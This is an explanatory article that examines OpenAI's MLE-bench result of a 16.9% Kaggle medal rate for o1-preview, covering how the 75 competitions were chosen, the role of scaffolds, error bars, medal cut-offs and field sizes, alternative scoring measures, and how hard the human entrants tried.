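# OpenAI's claim that an AI agent wins Kaggle medals in 17% of competitions, checked against the human leaderboards

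## What did OpenAI measure, and what does the 17% figure mean?

MLE-bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) that OpenAI published in October 2024. It measures how well AI systems do machine-learning engineering: preparing data, training models and running experiments to improve them. The tasks are 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. OpenAI had several AI systems attempt each competition, graded their entries on its own computers, and checked where each score would have placed in the final ranking of human entrants. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reported in *MLE-bench* that the best setup reached "at least the level of a Kaggle bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions".

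That figure, usually rounded to 17%, comes from an experiment in which OpenAI ran an AI agent and compared its results with past human results. OpenAI took the human results from Kaggle's leaderboards, which it copied between May and August 2024, rather than recruiting people to compete. Some of the competitions date from 2013.

### Kaggle and its medals

A Kaggle competition gives entrants a dataset and something to predict. In one of the 75, a group of British universities supplied the structures of molecules and asked entrants to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms. Entrants get training data with the answers and test data without them. They build a model, run it on the test data and upload a file of predictions, which Kaggle scores using a formula it published in advance. The molecule competition paid $12,500 for first place and $2,000 for fifth. Prizes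 across all 75 competitions came to about $1.95 million, an average of about $26,000 per competition.

Most Kaggle competitions have two leaderboards. While a competition runs, Kaggle shows a public leaderboard based on part of the test data. After it closes, Kaggle reveals the private leaderboard, which is based on the rest of the data and decides the result. The split exists because entrants who keep adjusting a model to raise their public score can fit it to the quirks of that part of the data. Chan and colleagues saw signs of this in past submissions, so they compared their agents only with the private leaderboards.

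Kaggle awards bronze, silver and gold medals to the teams near the top, with cut-offs that depend on how many teams took part. Bronze, for instance, goes to the top 40% when there are fewer than 250 teams and to the top 10% when there are a thousand or more. MLE-bench uses the same rule, so an AI system earns a medal if its score would have cleared the cut-off on the archived private leaderboard. OpenAI applied the rule to all 75 competitions, including some in which Kaggle never gave out medals. The 16.9% figure is a medal rate, the share of attempts that reach at least bronze. MLE-bench's results tables label it "any medal".

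### From 5,673 competitions to 75

OpenAI started from the 5,673 completed competitions in Meta Kaggle, a public dataset about Kaggle's history. It first dropped the Community Competitions because, it said, they get less rigorous vetting. That removed about nine in ten and left 586. Machine-learning engineers then screened those by hand, and at least two of them reviewed each competition in the final set.

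A competition had to call for engineering skills that still matter today, have a description complete enough to work from, use a scoring formula that OpenAI could compute on its own machines, and have a licence that allowed reuse. The engineers avoided competitions that needed downloads from other sites and those with data widely used outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST set of handwritten digits. They also required training and test data to come from the same distribution, because Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends, and when it does, OpenAI had to cut a new test set out of the public training data.

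The final set has 75 competitions, plus seven more for developers to practise on. The 75 make up 13% of the competitions that the engineers screened and a little over 1% of the original list. They were selected by judgement rather than at random, so the 17% figure applies only to these 75 competitions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge one bias in the selection. Kaggle problems of this kind come with a clear statement, clean data and a definite measure of success, whereas in real AI research working out the problem and the measure is often part of the job.

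The engineers also sorted the competitions by complexity. They labelled a competition Low if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding the time needed to train models. Medium meant two to ten hours, and High meant more than ten. These estimates are for an engineer using today's tools, and a sensible solution need not be good enough to win a medal.

### The agents and their 24 hours

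A language model by itself only produces text. To enter a Kaggle competition, it needs a program, called a scaffold, that passes it the task, runs the code it writes, returns the output or error message, and lets it try again. The model and scaffold, working in a loop without human help, make up an agent.

AIDE, the scaffold in the headline result, was built for Kaggle-style tasks. The model first writes a complete script that trains a predictor and saves a file of predictions. AIDE runs the script and records how well it did. The model then writes a new draft, repairs a script that crashed, or improves one that worked. The scripts form a tree, with each new version branching off the one it modifies. AIDE applies these steps to the promising branches, according to the summary in *Pro2 Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). This repeats until 24 hours have passed or the tree holds 500 scripts,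 and AIDE then submits the predictions from the script to which it gave the best score.

AIDE can get that final choice wrong because it can't see the real test scores. In a longer experiment, Chan and colleagues graded the script AIDE currently considered best every hour. The medal count sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a better script with a worse one.

OpenAI modified AIDE before using it. The revised prompts put more stress on producing a valid submission file, and the revised code treats any script that fails to produce one as buggy. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, gave the feedback on each script's output, whichever model had written the script. Chan and colleagues expect this to matter little, because the step is more about formatting than reasoning. The agent that scored 16.9% is therefore o1-preview writing code inside a modified AIDE, with GPT-4o reading the results.

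Each attempt ran on a machine with 36 virtual CPUs, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10, a graphics processor that speeds up model training. Agents could send their prediction file to a checker as often as they liked. The checker confirmed that the format was valid or returned an error, but it never gave a score. Human entrants got more feedback, since Kaggle often lets them make up to five submissions a day and see each one's score on the public leaderboard.

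The rules barred agents from looking up other people's solutions, which are easy to find on Kaggle and GitHub. They also barred a model from filling in the predictions from its own knowledge without training anything. To enforce these rules, OpenAI ran an automated check over the logs and code of every submission that won a medal. The check flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as possibly written by hand. Human reviewers judged all of these flags to be false alarms.

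### The results

OpenAI first tested GPT-4o in three scaffolds: AIDE and two general-purpose ones, MLAB and OpenHands. It then tested o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the best of the three. A run is one independent attempt at every competition. The figures below are percentages of attempts, and each medal column counts only submissions whose best medal was of that colour.

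| Model and scaffold | Runs | Valid submission | Above human median | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 16 | 82.8 | 29.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 16.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 36 | 54.9 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 3 | 51.1 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 7.6 ± 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 3 | 27.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |
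| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 3 | 52.0 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 ± 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 3 | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |

The choice of scaffold greatly affected the results. GPT-4o won medals about ten times as often in AIDE as in MLAB, and about twice as often as in OpenHands, with only a modest difference in how often it produced a valid file. This was partly because MLAB and OpenHands tended to stop early, sometimes within a few minutes, although their instructions were to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until the time ran out. The 16.9% therefore reflects both o1-preview and its scaffold, and a different scaffold around the same model could well have given a much lower number, or a higher one.

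About one in six of o1-preview's attempts ended without a valid submission, as did nearly half of GPT-4o's in AIDE, and all of these count as "no medal". The agents did not always use the format checker, and some ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk and ended their run. Across all attempts, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% and GPT-4o in 8.7%. Counting only valid submissions, the rates are about 20% and 16%, a much narrower gap. This calculation is rough because the two models may have failed on different competitions, but it suggests that a good part of o1-preview's lead came from producing valid submissions more often.

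Oddly, more than half of o1-preview's medals are gold, the hardest kind for a person to win, and bronze is its rarest. An agent that barely passed the cut-offs would win bronze most often and gold least often. In an average run o1-preview won about seven golds, and Chan and colleagues point out that a person needs five to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster. They caution that some of the 75 competitions never awarded medals, that the data and grading differ slightly from Kaggle's, and that the agents often had newer technology than the original entrants.

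OpenAI's o1-preview beat the median human entry in 29.4% of attempts. In the rest, it either did not beat the median or produced nothing that OpenAI could grade.

The complexity levels show where the medals came from. The last column multiplies each rate by the number of competitions.

| Level | Competitions | Engineer's time for a sensible solution | o1-preview's medal rate (%) | Medals in an average run |
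|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | under 2 hours | 34.3 ± 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Medium | 38 | 2 to 10 hours | 8.8 ± 1.1 | 3.3 |
| High | 15 | over 10 hours | 10.0 ± 1.9 | 1.5 |

About 60% of the medals came from the Low group, which holds under 30% of the competitions. Outside that group the agent won a medal in roughly one attempt in eleven. The labels do not separate Medium from High at all: the agent did slightly better on the supposedly harder set, by less than the margin of error. (Weighting the three rates by group size gives 16.5%, not 16.9%. Small mismatches like this one turn up elsewhere in the published tables, and nothing much hangs on them.)

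Results vary even more by type of problem. Chan and colleagues list 19 categories, and o1-preview never won a medal in eight of them, including object detection, image segmentation and forecasting. In image regression, which means predicting a number from a picture, it won one in 60% of attempts. Some categories contain only a handful of competitions, so their percentages are uncertain, but the 17% average clearly combines some problems on which the agent won medals fairly often with many on which it never won any.

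### What the 16.9% averages over

OpenAI ran the agent 16 times on each of 75 competitions, and about 200 of those 1,200 attempts, or 17%, earned a medal. An average run earned 12 or 13 medals, but not always in the same competitions, so the 17% doesn't refer to a fixed list of competitions.

A 17% medal rate could come from an agent that always wins a medal in the same 17% of competitions and never in the others, or from one that has a 17% chance in every competition. With eight tries per competition, the first agent would still win medals in only 17% of them, while the second would win at least one medal in about 77%. With eight tries, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions, which is between the two but closer to the first. It won medals reliably in some competitions, occasionally in others, and not at all in most.

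This bears on the error bar too. The ± 1.1 is one standard error, a measure of how far an estimate would typically stray through chance, and here the chance in question is the luck of individual runs. Its size matches the textbook formula for 1,200 independent attempts:

√(0.169 × 0.831 / 1,200) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

If OpenAI had run the same agent on the same 75 competitions another 16 times, the medal rate would probably have changed by no more than a point or two. An error bar that reflects this variation between runs is the right kind for comparing agents on MLE-bench, and o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance.

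A reader who takes 17% as a statement about Kaggle competitions in general needs a different one. Sixteen attempts at recognising whale calls say a good deal about whale calls and very little about how the agent would do on some competition outside the set. For that purpose there are 75 pieces of evidence and not 1,200:

√(0.169 × 0.831 / 75) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

The range within two standard errors of 17% then runs from about 8% to about 26%. The standard error of 4.3 points is an upper limit, reached only if the agent, like the first imaginary one, always wins a medal in some competitions and never in the others. The true standard error is probably a little lower.

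The benchmark's public code repository allows a rough check. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the repository's front page from April 2025 that shows 16.9 ± 1.1, but a later version of the results table lists the same agent at 17.12% ± 0.61. If the 0.61 is the spread between the same 16 runs, measured directly, then the error from the choice of competitions is between 3.5 and 4 points, which is much larger than the change from 16.9% to 17.12%.

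Even the larger error bar assumes that the 75 competitions are a random sample of the ones of interest, which they are not, so it does not account for the effect of how they were chosen. AIDE's history shows how large that effect can be. Weco AI, which built AIDE, had claimed that it beat more than half of human competitors on a set of Kaggle data-science contests. Chan and colleagues found that on MLE-bench, the models available at the time of that claim would have passed the human median only about 10% of the time. The two claims may not measure exactly the same thing, but Chan and colleagues took the gap as evidence that their competitions are harder, which seems a fair reading.

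### Medal rates in late 2026

The 17% dates from 2024, and the rates reported for newer agents on the same 75 competitions are about four times as high. Chen and colleagues, a team from Google and Johns Hopkins University, report 70.7% for their agent after 24 hours and 76.0% after 48, from one run at each time limit, on a single A100 (a more powerful processor than the A10) and with web research allowed. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports 70.22% ± 1.18 over three 24-hour runs with up to two processors, and an estimated 63.56% with one. Chen and colleagues call their 76.0% the highest rate reported on the full benchmark, but they exclude entries that used feedback from the hidden test set. The repository's table includes one such entry, from February 2026, at 77.78%. The newer setups also differ greatly from OpenAI's original one. ML-Master 2.0, an agent with a rate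 of 56.4%, ran on two processors. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), another evaluation on all 75 competitions, lists it as starting with "prior wisdom" from 407 Kaggle competitions. Newer results may already have changed the top figure.

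## How are the medal thresholds set, and does a medal mean the same in every competition?

Kaggle's medal rule, which MLE-bench copies, sets each cut-off as a rank on the final leaderboard. Chan and colleagues give the ranks for four sizes of field:

| | Under 100 teams | 100 to 249 | 250 to 999 | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | top 10% | top 10 | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
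| Silver | top 20% | top 20% | top 50 | top 5% |
| Bronze | top 40% | top 40% | top 100 | top 10% |

The extra 0.2% adds one gold place for every 500 teams.

OpenAI's grading function, `rank_score()`, counts the teams on the archived leaderboard, calculates the rank needed for each medal (rounding fractions down) and looks up the score at that rank. An agent wins the medal if it equals or beats that score. The function doesn't add agents to the leaderboard, so any number of them can win gold in the same competition. But an agent that only ties the human median doesn't count as beating it.

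In a field of 2,000 teams, gold goes down to place 10 + 0.002 × 2,000 = 14. The same arithmetic for five sizes of field gives these cut-offs:

| Teams | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5th place (10%) | 10th (20%) | 20th (40%) |
| 200 | 10th (5%) | 40th (20%) | 80th (40%) |
| 500 | 11th (2.2%) | 50th (10%) | 100th (20%) |
| 2,000 | 14th (0.7%) | 100th (5%) | 200th (10%) |
| 5,000 | 20th (0.4%) | 250th (5%) | 500th (10%) |

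A team drawn at random from the field of 50 is four times as likely to hold a medal as one drawn from the field of 2,000. For gold, a team in the smallest field in the table is 25 times as likely to win as one in the largest. The share of teams that earn bronze or better falls only between 250 and 1,000 teams, because the cut-off stays at 100th place while the field quadruples.

### Fields of different sizes

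Chan and colleagues write that the cut-offs vary with the number of entrants so that "a given medal should always reflect a similar level of achievement". They present this as the rule's purpose and don't claim to have tested it. Whether the rule achieves it depends on what kind of teams account for the extra entrants in larger competitions.

Suppose one competition has 250 teams and another has 1,000. Bronze goes to the top 100 in both. If each has 200 serious teams and the rest only dabble, a team must finish in the top half of the serious teams to win bronze in either, so the medal means the same thing. But if the larger field has the same mix of skill as the smaller one, it has 800 serious teams, and a team must finish in the top eighth of them to win bronze.

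Kaggle's rule for bronze fits the first case up to 1,000 teams. Beyond that, Kaggle gives bronze to a fixed share of teams, which makes sense only if the additional teams are about as good as the existing ones. The gold rule makes sense only if growth brings in hardly any top-class teams, whatever the size of the field. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but there is no particular reason to expect them to hold in all 75 competitions.

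In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the number of teams in 17 of MLE-bench's 22 Low competitions, along with the medals their own agents won. They tested six versions of AIDE, with a small open model writing the code. Each version made three eight-hour attempts at each competition, for a total of 306 submissions.

Ten of the 17 competitions had more than 1,000 teams. In those, the agents won 20 medals from 180 submissions, or 11%. In the seven smaller competitions, they won 47 medals from 126 submissions, or 37%. This difference is not strong evidence that medals are easier to win in smaller competitions, because 46 of the 47 medals came from three of the seven, and the other four produced one in total. The tasks in those three were spotting insulting comments (50 teams), predicting properties of transparent conductors (879 teams), and predicting which requests for free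 pizza would succeed (462 teams, with a flaw in the data that gives the answers away).

The conductor competition had 879 teams and gave bronze to the top 11%, almost as strict a threshold as in a field of thousands, yet 15 of the agents' 18 submissions won a medal. A competition to identify birds from recordings had only 81 teams and gave bronze to the top 40%, but the agents won no medals there. The type of problem seems to have mattered more for these agents than the number of teams, although seven small fields are too few to separate the two effects.

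The evidence that medals don't reflect equal achievement is stronger for gold. In the insults competition, gold requires a place in the top five of 50, and 17 of the agents' 18 submissions achieved it. In the other 16 competitions combined, the same agents won 14 golds from 288 submissions. The small field is not the only explanation, because a modern language model has an obvious advantage at recognising insults. Still, it is hard to believe that a gold medal there reflects the same achievement as one in a competition with 1,300 teams, where gold means roughly the top 1%.

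### Competitions that never awarded medals

Kaggle never gave out medals in some of the competitions, so an agent that reaches "bronze" in one of them has matched a rank for which no person received a medal. Chan and colleagues don't say which competitions these are. Three are recognizable from their names: two from the Tabular Playground Series (December 2021 and May 2022) and one called whale-categorization-playground. Kaggle uses "playground" for practice contests, which usually carry no medals. There are probably more, since Kaggle doesn't put the word in the name of every such contest. According to a guide from the publisher Packt, a competition's page on Kaggle shows whether it awards points and medals, so a reader could compile the list by checking all 75 pages.

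The effect on the 16.9% figure depends on how many such contests there are. An average run of o1-preview earned about 12.7 medals. Dropping the three named contests would raise the agent's rate to 12.7 / 72, or 17.6%, if it had never won a medal in any of them, and lower it to 9.7 / 72, or 13.4%, if it had won a medal in all three every time. Dropping ten contests would give a range from 4% to 19.5%. The extremes are unlikely. OpenAI has released grading reports for these runs, so anyone with a list of the contests could calculate the exact figure.

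It is unclear whether the true figure would be higher or lower. With no medals to win, strong competitors have less reason to enter or to keep refining their models, which would make the cut-offs easier to reach. But practice contests tend to have simple problems that many teams solve almost perfectly, so the scores near the top can be almost identical.

### Crowded leaderboards

OpenAI lists three of the 75 competitions as having crowded leaderboards, where the top score and the median differ very little. Two are the Tabular Playground contests. The third is a competition to classify toxic online comments, which had 4,539 teams. On a leaderboard like this, a tiny improvement can move an entry past hundreds of teams, and an entry almost as good as the winner's can miss a medal.

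The aerial-cactus-identification competition isn't on OpenAI's list, but it shows the problem at its most extreme. Entrants had to decide whether aerial photographs contained a cactus. The scoring formula, AUC, measures how often a model rates a photo with a cactus as more likely to contain one than a photo without, across all such pairs. Ko and colleagues found that 150 of the 1,221 teams have a perfect score of 1.0.

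With 1,221 teams, the cut-offs for gold, silver and bronze fall at 12th, 61st and 122nd place. Teams with perfect scores hold all three places, so every medal requires exactly 1.0. A perfect entry wins gold, and no entry can win silver or bronze. Under MLE-bench's rule, all 150 teams with perfect scores would have earned gold, although the rule is meant to reward only 12. An entry that scores 0.99996, which orders four pairs in 100,000 incorrectly, ranks at the 87.7th percentile and wins no medal.

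A competition to identify plants from their leaves is a less extreme case. Of its 1,596 teams, 24 share a perfect score, so gold again requires a perfect score, but silver and bronze do not.

Leaderboards like these may explain some of the surplus of golds among o1-preview's medals. When the cut-offs for different medals are the same or very close, an agent that wins any medal tends to win gold. For example, Ko and colleagues' agents won two medals in the cactus competition and four in the December 2021 Playground contest, all of them gold. We would need a breakdown by competition to tell how much of o1-preview's surplus arose this way.

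### The same submissions scored three ways

Medals divide results into a few categories and ignore differences within them. An entry just below bronze counts the same as one in last place, or as no entry at all. Ko and colleagues argue that this makes medals a poor way to compare agents and prefer the percentile score, the share of leaderboard entries that a submission beats.

Twelve of the 17 competitions produced no golds, and nine produced no medals at all, so those nine can't distinguish the versions by medal rate. In the bird competition, for example, the six versions' average percentiles ranged from 0 to 36.6, but none won a medal. The insults competition produced 17 of the 31 golds, but nearly every submission won one there, so it barely distinguished the versions either. The comparison by gold rate therefore depends mainly on the other 14 golds, from four competitions, and a single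 lucky run shifts a version's gold rate by two percentage points.

The five new versions of AIDE use a small model to predict a script's output before AIDE runs it, but they use the predictions differently. For instance, Pairwise compares candidate scripts two at a time, while Fusion combines several into a new one. The table covers 51 submissions for each version and counts invalid ones as percentile zero.

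| Version | Golds | Medals of any colour | Any-medal rate (%) | Invalid submissions | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AIDE | 6 | 11 | 21.6 | 11 | 36.9 |
| Sequential | 6 | 11 | 21.6 | 5 | 41.1 |
| Pairwise | 8 | 14 | 27.5 | 4 | 42.8 |
| Fusion | 3 | 11 | 21.6 | 2 | 47.2 |
| Best-of-N | 3 | 9 | 17.6 | 6 | 39.5 |
| UCB | 5 | 11 | 21.6 | 6 | 45.1 |

The original AIDE wins twice as many gold medals as Fusion but ranks last by percentile, where Fusion ranks first. Ko and colleagues point out this reversal, but they compare gold medals, whereas MLE-bench's headline figure counts medals of any colour. By that count the two versions tie at 11 medals each, so their percentile order is lost but not reversed.

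Most of the percentile gap comes from Fusion producing a valid file more often, 49 times out of 51 compared with 40 for the original. Among valid submissions, the averages are 49.1 for Fusion and 47.0 for the original. In a further set of 12-hour runs, Fusion's overall lead shrank to 2.1 points, with a standard error of 3.1. Percentile scores can register small differences between agents, but this one may be due to chance.

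Ko and colleagues also have a stake in the choice of measure, because their paper proposes the five new versions of AIDE. All five beat the original on mean percentile, but four are no better on golds and four are no better on medals of any colour. Their arithmetic about the medal cut-offs is sound regardless.

### Percentiles, normalised scores and medals

Other researchers have moved away from medals too. According to Ko and colleagues, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2026), who built the research agent AIRA_2, rank agents by percentile because medal cut-offs amplify noise and hide progress on hard competitions. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a training and testing environment that reuses 68 of MLE-bench's competitions, stores the human leaderboards to rank agents' scores against people's.

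A normalised score dispenses with rank and uses the size of the score itself. Chan and colleagues used one in a side experiment, with the sample submission (the placeholder file that shows entrants the required format) as zero and the gold cut-off as one:

normalised score = (agent's score − sample score) / (gold score − sample score)

Ko and colleagues report that *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster et al., 2026) also uses a continuous normalised score. Upgini's *MLE-Bench Tabular Leaderboard* uses runs submitted to MLE-bench to re-rank the agents on the competitions with tabular data (data in rows and columns). It replaces the medal rate with a normalised score to compare results on different scales.

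These measures can give very different results for the same entry. The cactus entry that scored 0.99996 wins no medal, but its percentile score is 87.7. Its normalised score is 0.9999 if the sample submission scores 0.5, as a file with the same guess for every photo would.

Each alternative also has weaknesses. Crowding distorts percentiles as well as medals. In a competition to convert written English into its spoken form, Ko and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th. A percentile also depends on how many weak teams entered, since beating each one raises it. Normalised scores don't depend on the number of teams, but almost everyone scores near one on an easy problem, so the last small improvement hardly changes the score, even though it may have taken the winners weeks.

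The mean percentile is higher for Fusion, but it also doesn't show how the two agents' results differ. Pairwise won eight golds, but its other valid submissions averaged only the 36th percentile. Fusion won three golds, and its other valid submissions averaged the 46th. Someone who wants dependable, middling work would pick Fusion, while someone who wants to know whether the agent can ever match strong competitors would look at Pairwise's golds.

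OpenAI's claim is about matching strong competitors, and medals have several advantages for that purpose. They set a high standard. Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, so a score near 100% would place an agent among the best Kagglers after years of effort, although those nine chose which competitions to enter and their medals were real ones. The standard is also familiar to people in the field. The competition platform SIGNATE uses almost the same bands in its *Ranking System*, with identical cut-offs for silver and bronze. And because Kaggle set the rule for people, OpenAI couldn't adjust it to make its agent look better. Medals also give a single figure across competitions, which raw scores would not, since the competitions use different formulas.

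A medal rate would still be misleading if many attempts fell just short of bronze, but o1-preview seems to have had few near misses in OpenAI's results. It beat the human median in 29.4% of attempts, and subtracting its medal rate leaves only about 12.5% between the median and the bronze cut-off. Another 53% were valid but no better than the median. In a competition with a thousand or more human teams, 10% win medals and about 40% finish between bronze and the median. The agent reached medal level more often than it landed in that middle band, which an average percentile would have hidden.

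## Who are the human entrants, and how hard did they try?

Anyone with a Kaggle account can usually get onto a competition's leaderboard by uploading one valid file. Some teams do only that. Some copy a public notebook, a runnable document in which another entrant shares code, and submit its output. Others spend months on the problem. The leaderboard counts each as one team, so all of them affect the human median and many affect the medal cut-offs.

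### Submissions and hours

The average number of submissions per team in the Meta Kaggle archive is weak evidence of how hard entrants tried in the 75 MLE-bench competitions. *Stranded Credentials* (2026) reports that the July 2026 copy of the archive holds 18.7 million submissions from 9.3 million teams, or about two per team, which makes entrants look very casual. But the archive covers 11,930 competitions, and only 460 of those could award medals. Most of the others are Community Competitions, which OpenAI left out of MLE-bench.

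*Stranded Credentials* also follows 197,561 people through 214 competitions that closed between 2018 and 2025. They made 444,698 entries, an average of 2.25 each. Because everyone entered at least once, at most 14% can have entered ten or more times. Most people who try these competitions therefore enter only occasionally, although a small group of regulars could still hold many of the places on any one leaderboard.

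One of the 75 competitions ran for three months in 2023 and asked entrants to work out the direction of neutrinos from signals in Antarctic ice. *Public Kaggle Competition "IceCube – Neutrinos in Deep Ice"* (2023) reports that 6,460 people signed up but only 901 submitted a valid solution, 100 of them new to Kaggle. They formed 812 teams and made 11,206 submissions, about 14 per team. Six in seven of the people who signed up never reached the leaderboard, so comparing the AI agent with the leaderboard leaves out the least committed.

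An average of 14 can hide large differences between teams. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (2021) breaks down submissions for a contest outside MLE-bench, in which 299 teams tried to trace engineered DNA to the lab that designed it. The top 10% of teams averaged 49.1 submissions and the bottom 10% averaged 1.4. The overall average works out at about 13, close to the neutrino competition's. The rank correlation between a team's number of submissions and its accuracy was 0.82 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). If the neutrino competition followed the same pattern, teams in its medal zone submitted dozens of times and those at the bottom submitted once or twice.

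Persistence may not cause all of that, because a team that is doing well has more reason to continue. It also doesn't help everywhere. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) found only a minor correlation between submissions and performance among 226 teams making forecasts and investment decisions, but luck probably matters more in financial markets than in a typical Kaggle problem. On Kaggle, the gains from repeated submissions seem to be mostly real. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions and found that improvements on the public leaderboard generally carried over to the private one. The sample includes two of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, which drew 24,263 and 5,859 submissions.

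There is also some evidence that one-off entries don't dominate the leaderboard. *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (2020) measured the days between each team's first and last submissions in the molecule competition, and concluded that most teams stayed engaged throughout. This measure can overstate engagement because it groups together all teams with a gap of more than three weeks, so a team that submitted once early on and once near the end would look fully engaged. Still, a team that submits only once has a gap of zero days, and such teams were evidently a minority in this competition.

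Figures for hours worked are scarcer. *Biomedical image analysis competitions* (2022), a survey of entrants to scientific imaging contests, reports that respondents typically spent 80 working hours developing a method, although 54% had never entered a competition before. People who answer such surveys are probably more committed than the average Kaggle entrant. In the blog post *win thoughts*, a Kaggle Competitions Master (the rank below Grandmaster) estimates that winning a silver medal or better takes about 200 hours.

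### How strong is the median team?

Teams can copy good work from others, so even if many of them barely try, the median may be harder to beat than their effort suggests. Kaggle encourages people to share code and has a separate Grandmaster title for it. As richolson explains in *im a kaggle grandmaster*, people earn that title through other users' votes on their notebooks rather than through competition results. Entrants also trade advice. In a Kaggle contest to predict the energy use of buildings, 713 competitors took part in the forum, writing 293 posts and 2,508 comments, according to *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020).

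Someone who spends ten minutes copying a strong notebook can therefore finish above someone who worked alone for a week. OpenAI barred its agents from copying. Chan and colleagues compared the code behind each of the agents' medal-winning submissions with the 50 top notebooks for that competition, and would have disqualified any that was more than 60% similar to one of them, but none was. The median team may have done less work than the agent and still had a better starting point. Submission counts don't distinguish copied entries from original ones, so we can't use them to determine how strong the median team is.

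The median also varies between sets of competitions, since a contest full of beginners has a weaker median than one full of professionals. That could explain some of the difference between Weco AI's claim that AIDE beats more than half of human competitors and the roughly 10% that Chan and colleagues found on MLE-bench. They attribute the difference to harder problems.

Part of the difference may also come from how each figure is calculated. "Beats half of the competitors" could refer to an average percentile, whereas OpenAI counted the competitions in which an agent passes the median. Suppose an agent finishes at the 45th percentile in nine competitions and the 96th in the tenth. Its average percentile is just over 50, so on average it beats half of the human teams, but it passes the median in only 10% of the competitions.

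### Casual entries and the medal cut-offs

When Kaggle awards medals to a percentage of the teams, each additional casual team makes a medal slightly easier to win. The size of the effect depends on the number of teams. The table starts with only serious teams, then doubles the field by adding casual teams, none of which come near a medal.

| Serious teams | Casual teams added | Bronze cut-off before and after | Gold cut-off before and after |
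|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 40th, then 80th | 10th, then 10th |
| 250 | 250 | 100th, then 100th | 10th, then 11th |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100th, then 200th | 12th, then 14th |

With the casual teams included, 80% of the serious teams in the smallest field win a medal instead of 40%. In the largest field, bronze goes to the top 20% of serious teams instead of the top 10%. In the middle field, the bronze cutoff stays at 100th place. The gold cutoff hardly changes in any of the three.

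Judging by the molecule competition, half would be a high share of casual teams for competitions like the 75. If 30% of the teams in a large field are casual, a team needs to finish in the top 14% of the serious teams to win bronze. Casual entries therefore make bronze and silver noticeably easier to win in large fields and much easier in small ones. They affect the agent's golds least.

### A random team's chance of a medal

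The share of teams that win Kaggle medals depends on the size of the competition. A randomly chosen team has a 40% chance of a medal in a competition with fewer than 250 teams, a 10% chance in one with 1,000 or more, and a chance somewhere between the two in a mid-sized one. A medal rate of 16.9% is therefore not enough to show that an agent is better than a typical entrant. That rate would be well above chance if all 75 competitions were large and well below it if they were all small.

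A random team's average chance of a medal across the 75 competitions depends on how many teams entered each one. Ko and colleagues published enough figures to calculate or estimate the chance for 17 of the 22 Low competitions. Ten of those had more than 1,000 teams, so the chance was 10% in each. It was 40% in the insults and bird competitions, 22% in the pizza competition and 11% in the conductor competition. The other three had fewer than 1,000 teams, so the chance in each was between 10% and 40%. The average over the 17 is therefore between 14% and 20%.

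On the Low competitions, o1-preview did clearly better than that. It won medals in 34.3% of attempts, while a random team's average chance over all 22 could be at most 24%, even if the five competitions without figures all had small fields.

The agent did much worse outside the Low group, with a medal rate of 8.8% on the Medium competitions and 10.0% on the High ones. A random human team has at least about a 10% chance of a medal, whatever the size of the field, so on these 53 competitions the agent won medals no more often than a random team would have, and probably less often. In the neutrino competition, one of the 53, a random team had a 12% chance.

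Across all 75 competitions, a random team's average chance of a medal is at least 11%. It would equal the agent's 16.9% if about 17 of the competitions had fewer than 250 teams and the rest had 1,000 or more. That is plausible, because ten have "fgvc" in their names, which marks contests attached to an academic workshop on image recognition, and such contests often draw few teams. An average in the high teens would not be surprising. Anyone who downloads the benchmark can calculate the exact figure from the archived leaderboards that come with it.

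Two differences between the agent and a random team affect how to read this comparison, and both favour the agent. The first is that the agent's invalid submissions count as failures (without them its medal rate would be about 20%), whereas a person who never submits a valid file doesn't appear on the leaderboard. Counting everyone who signed up would lower the human rate drastically. In the neutrino competition, the 100 teams at or above the bronze cut-off can't have had more than 189 members between them, which is under 3% of the people who registered. (Most of those people probably never tried, so that figure is too harsh on the humans.)

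People also choose their competitions, whereas the agent had to attempt all 75, on subjects from whale calls to brain scans. The teams on the molecule leaderboard chose to predict magnetic interactions, and some of them presumably knew some chemistry. If the teams in each field picked a problem that suited them, matching a random one is harder than it sounds.

### More golds than chance, and more losses

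The overall medal rate doesn't show how unusual the agent's results are. The table compares them with those of a random team in a field of 2,000.

| Result | Random team (%) | o1-preview in AIDE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.7 | 9.4 |
| Silver | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Bronze | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Above the median, no medal | 40.0 | 12.5 |
| At or below the median | 50.0 | 53.4 |
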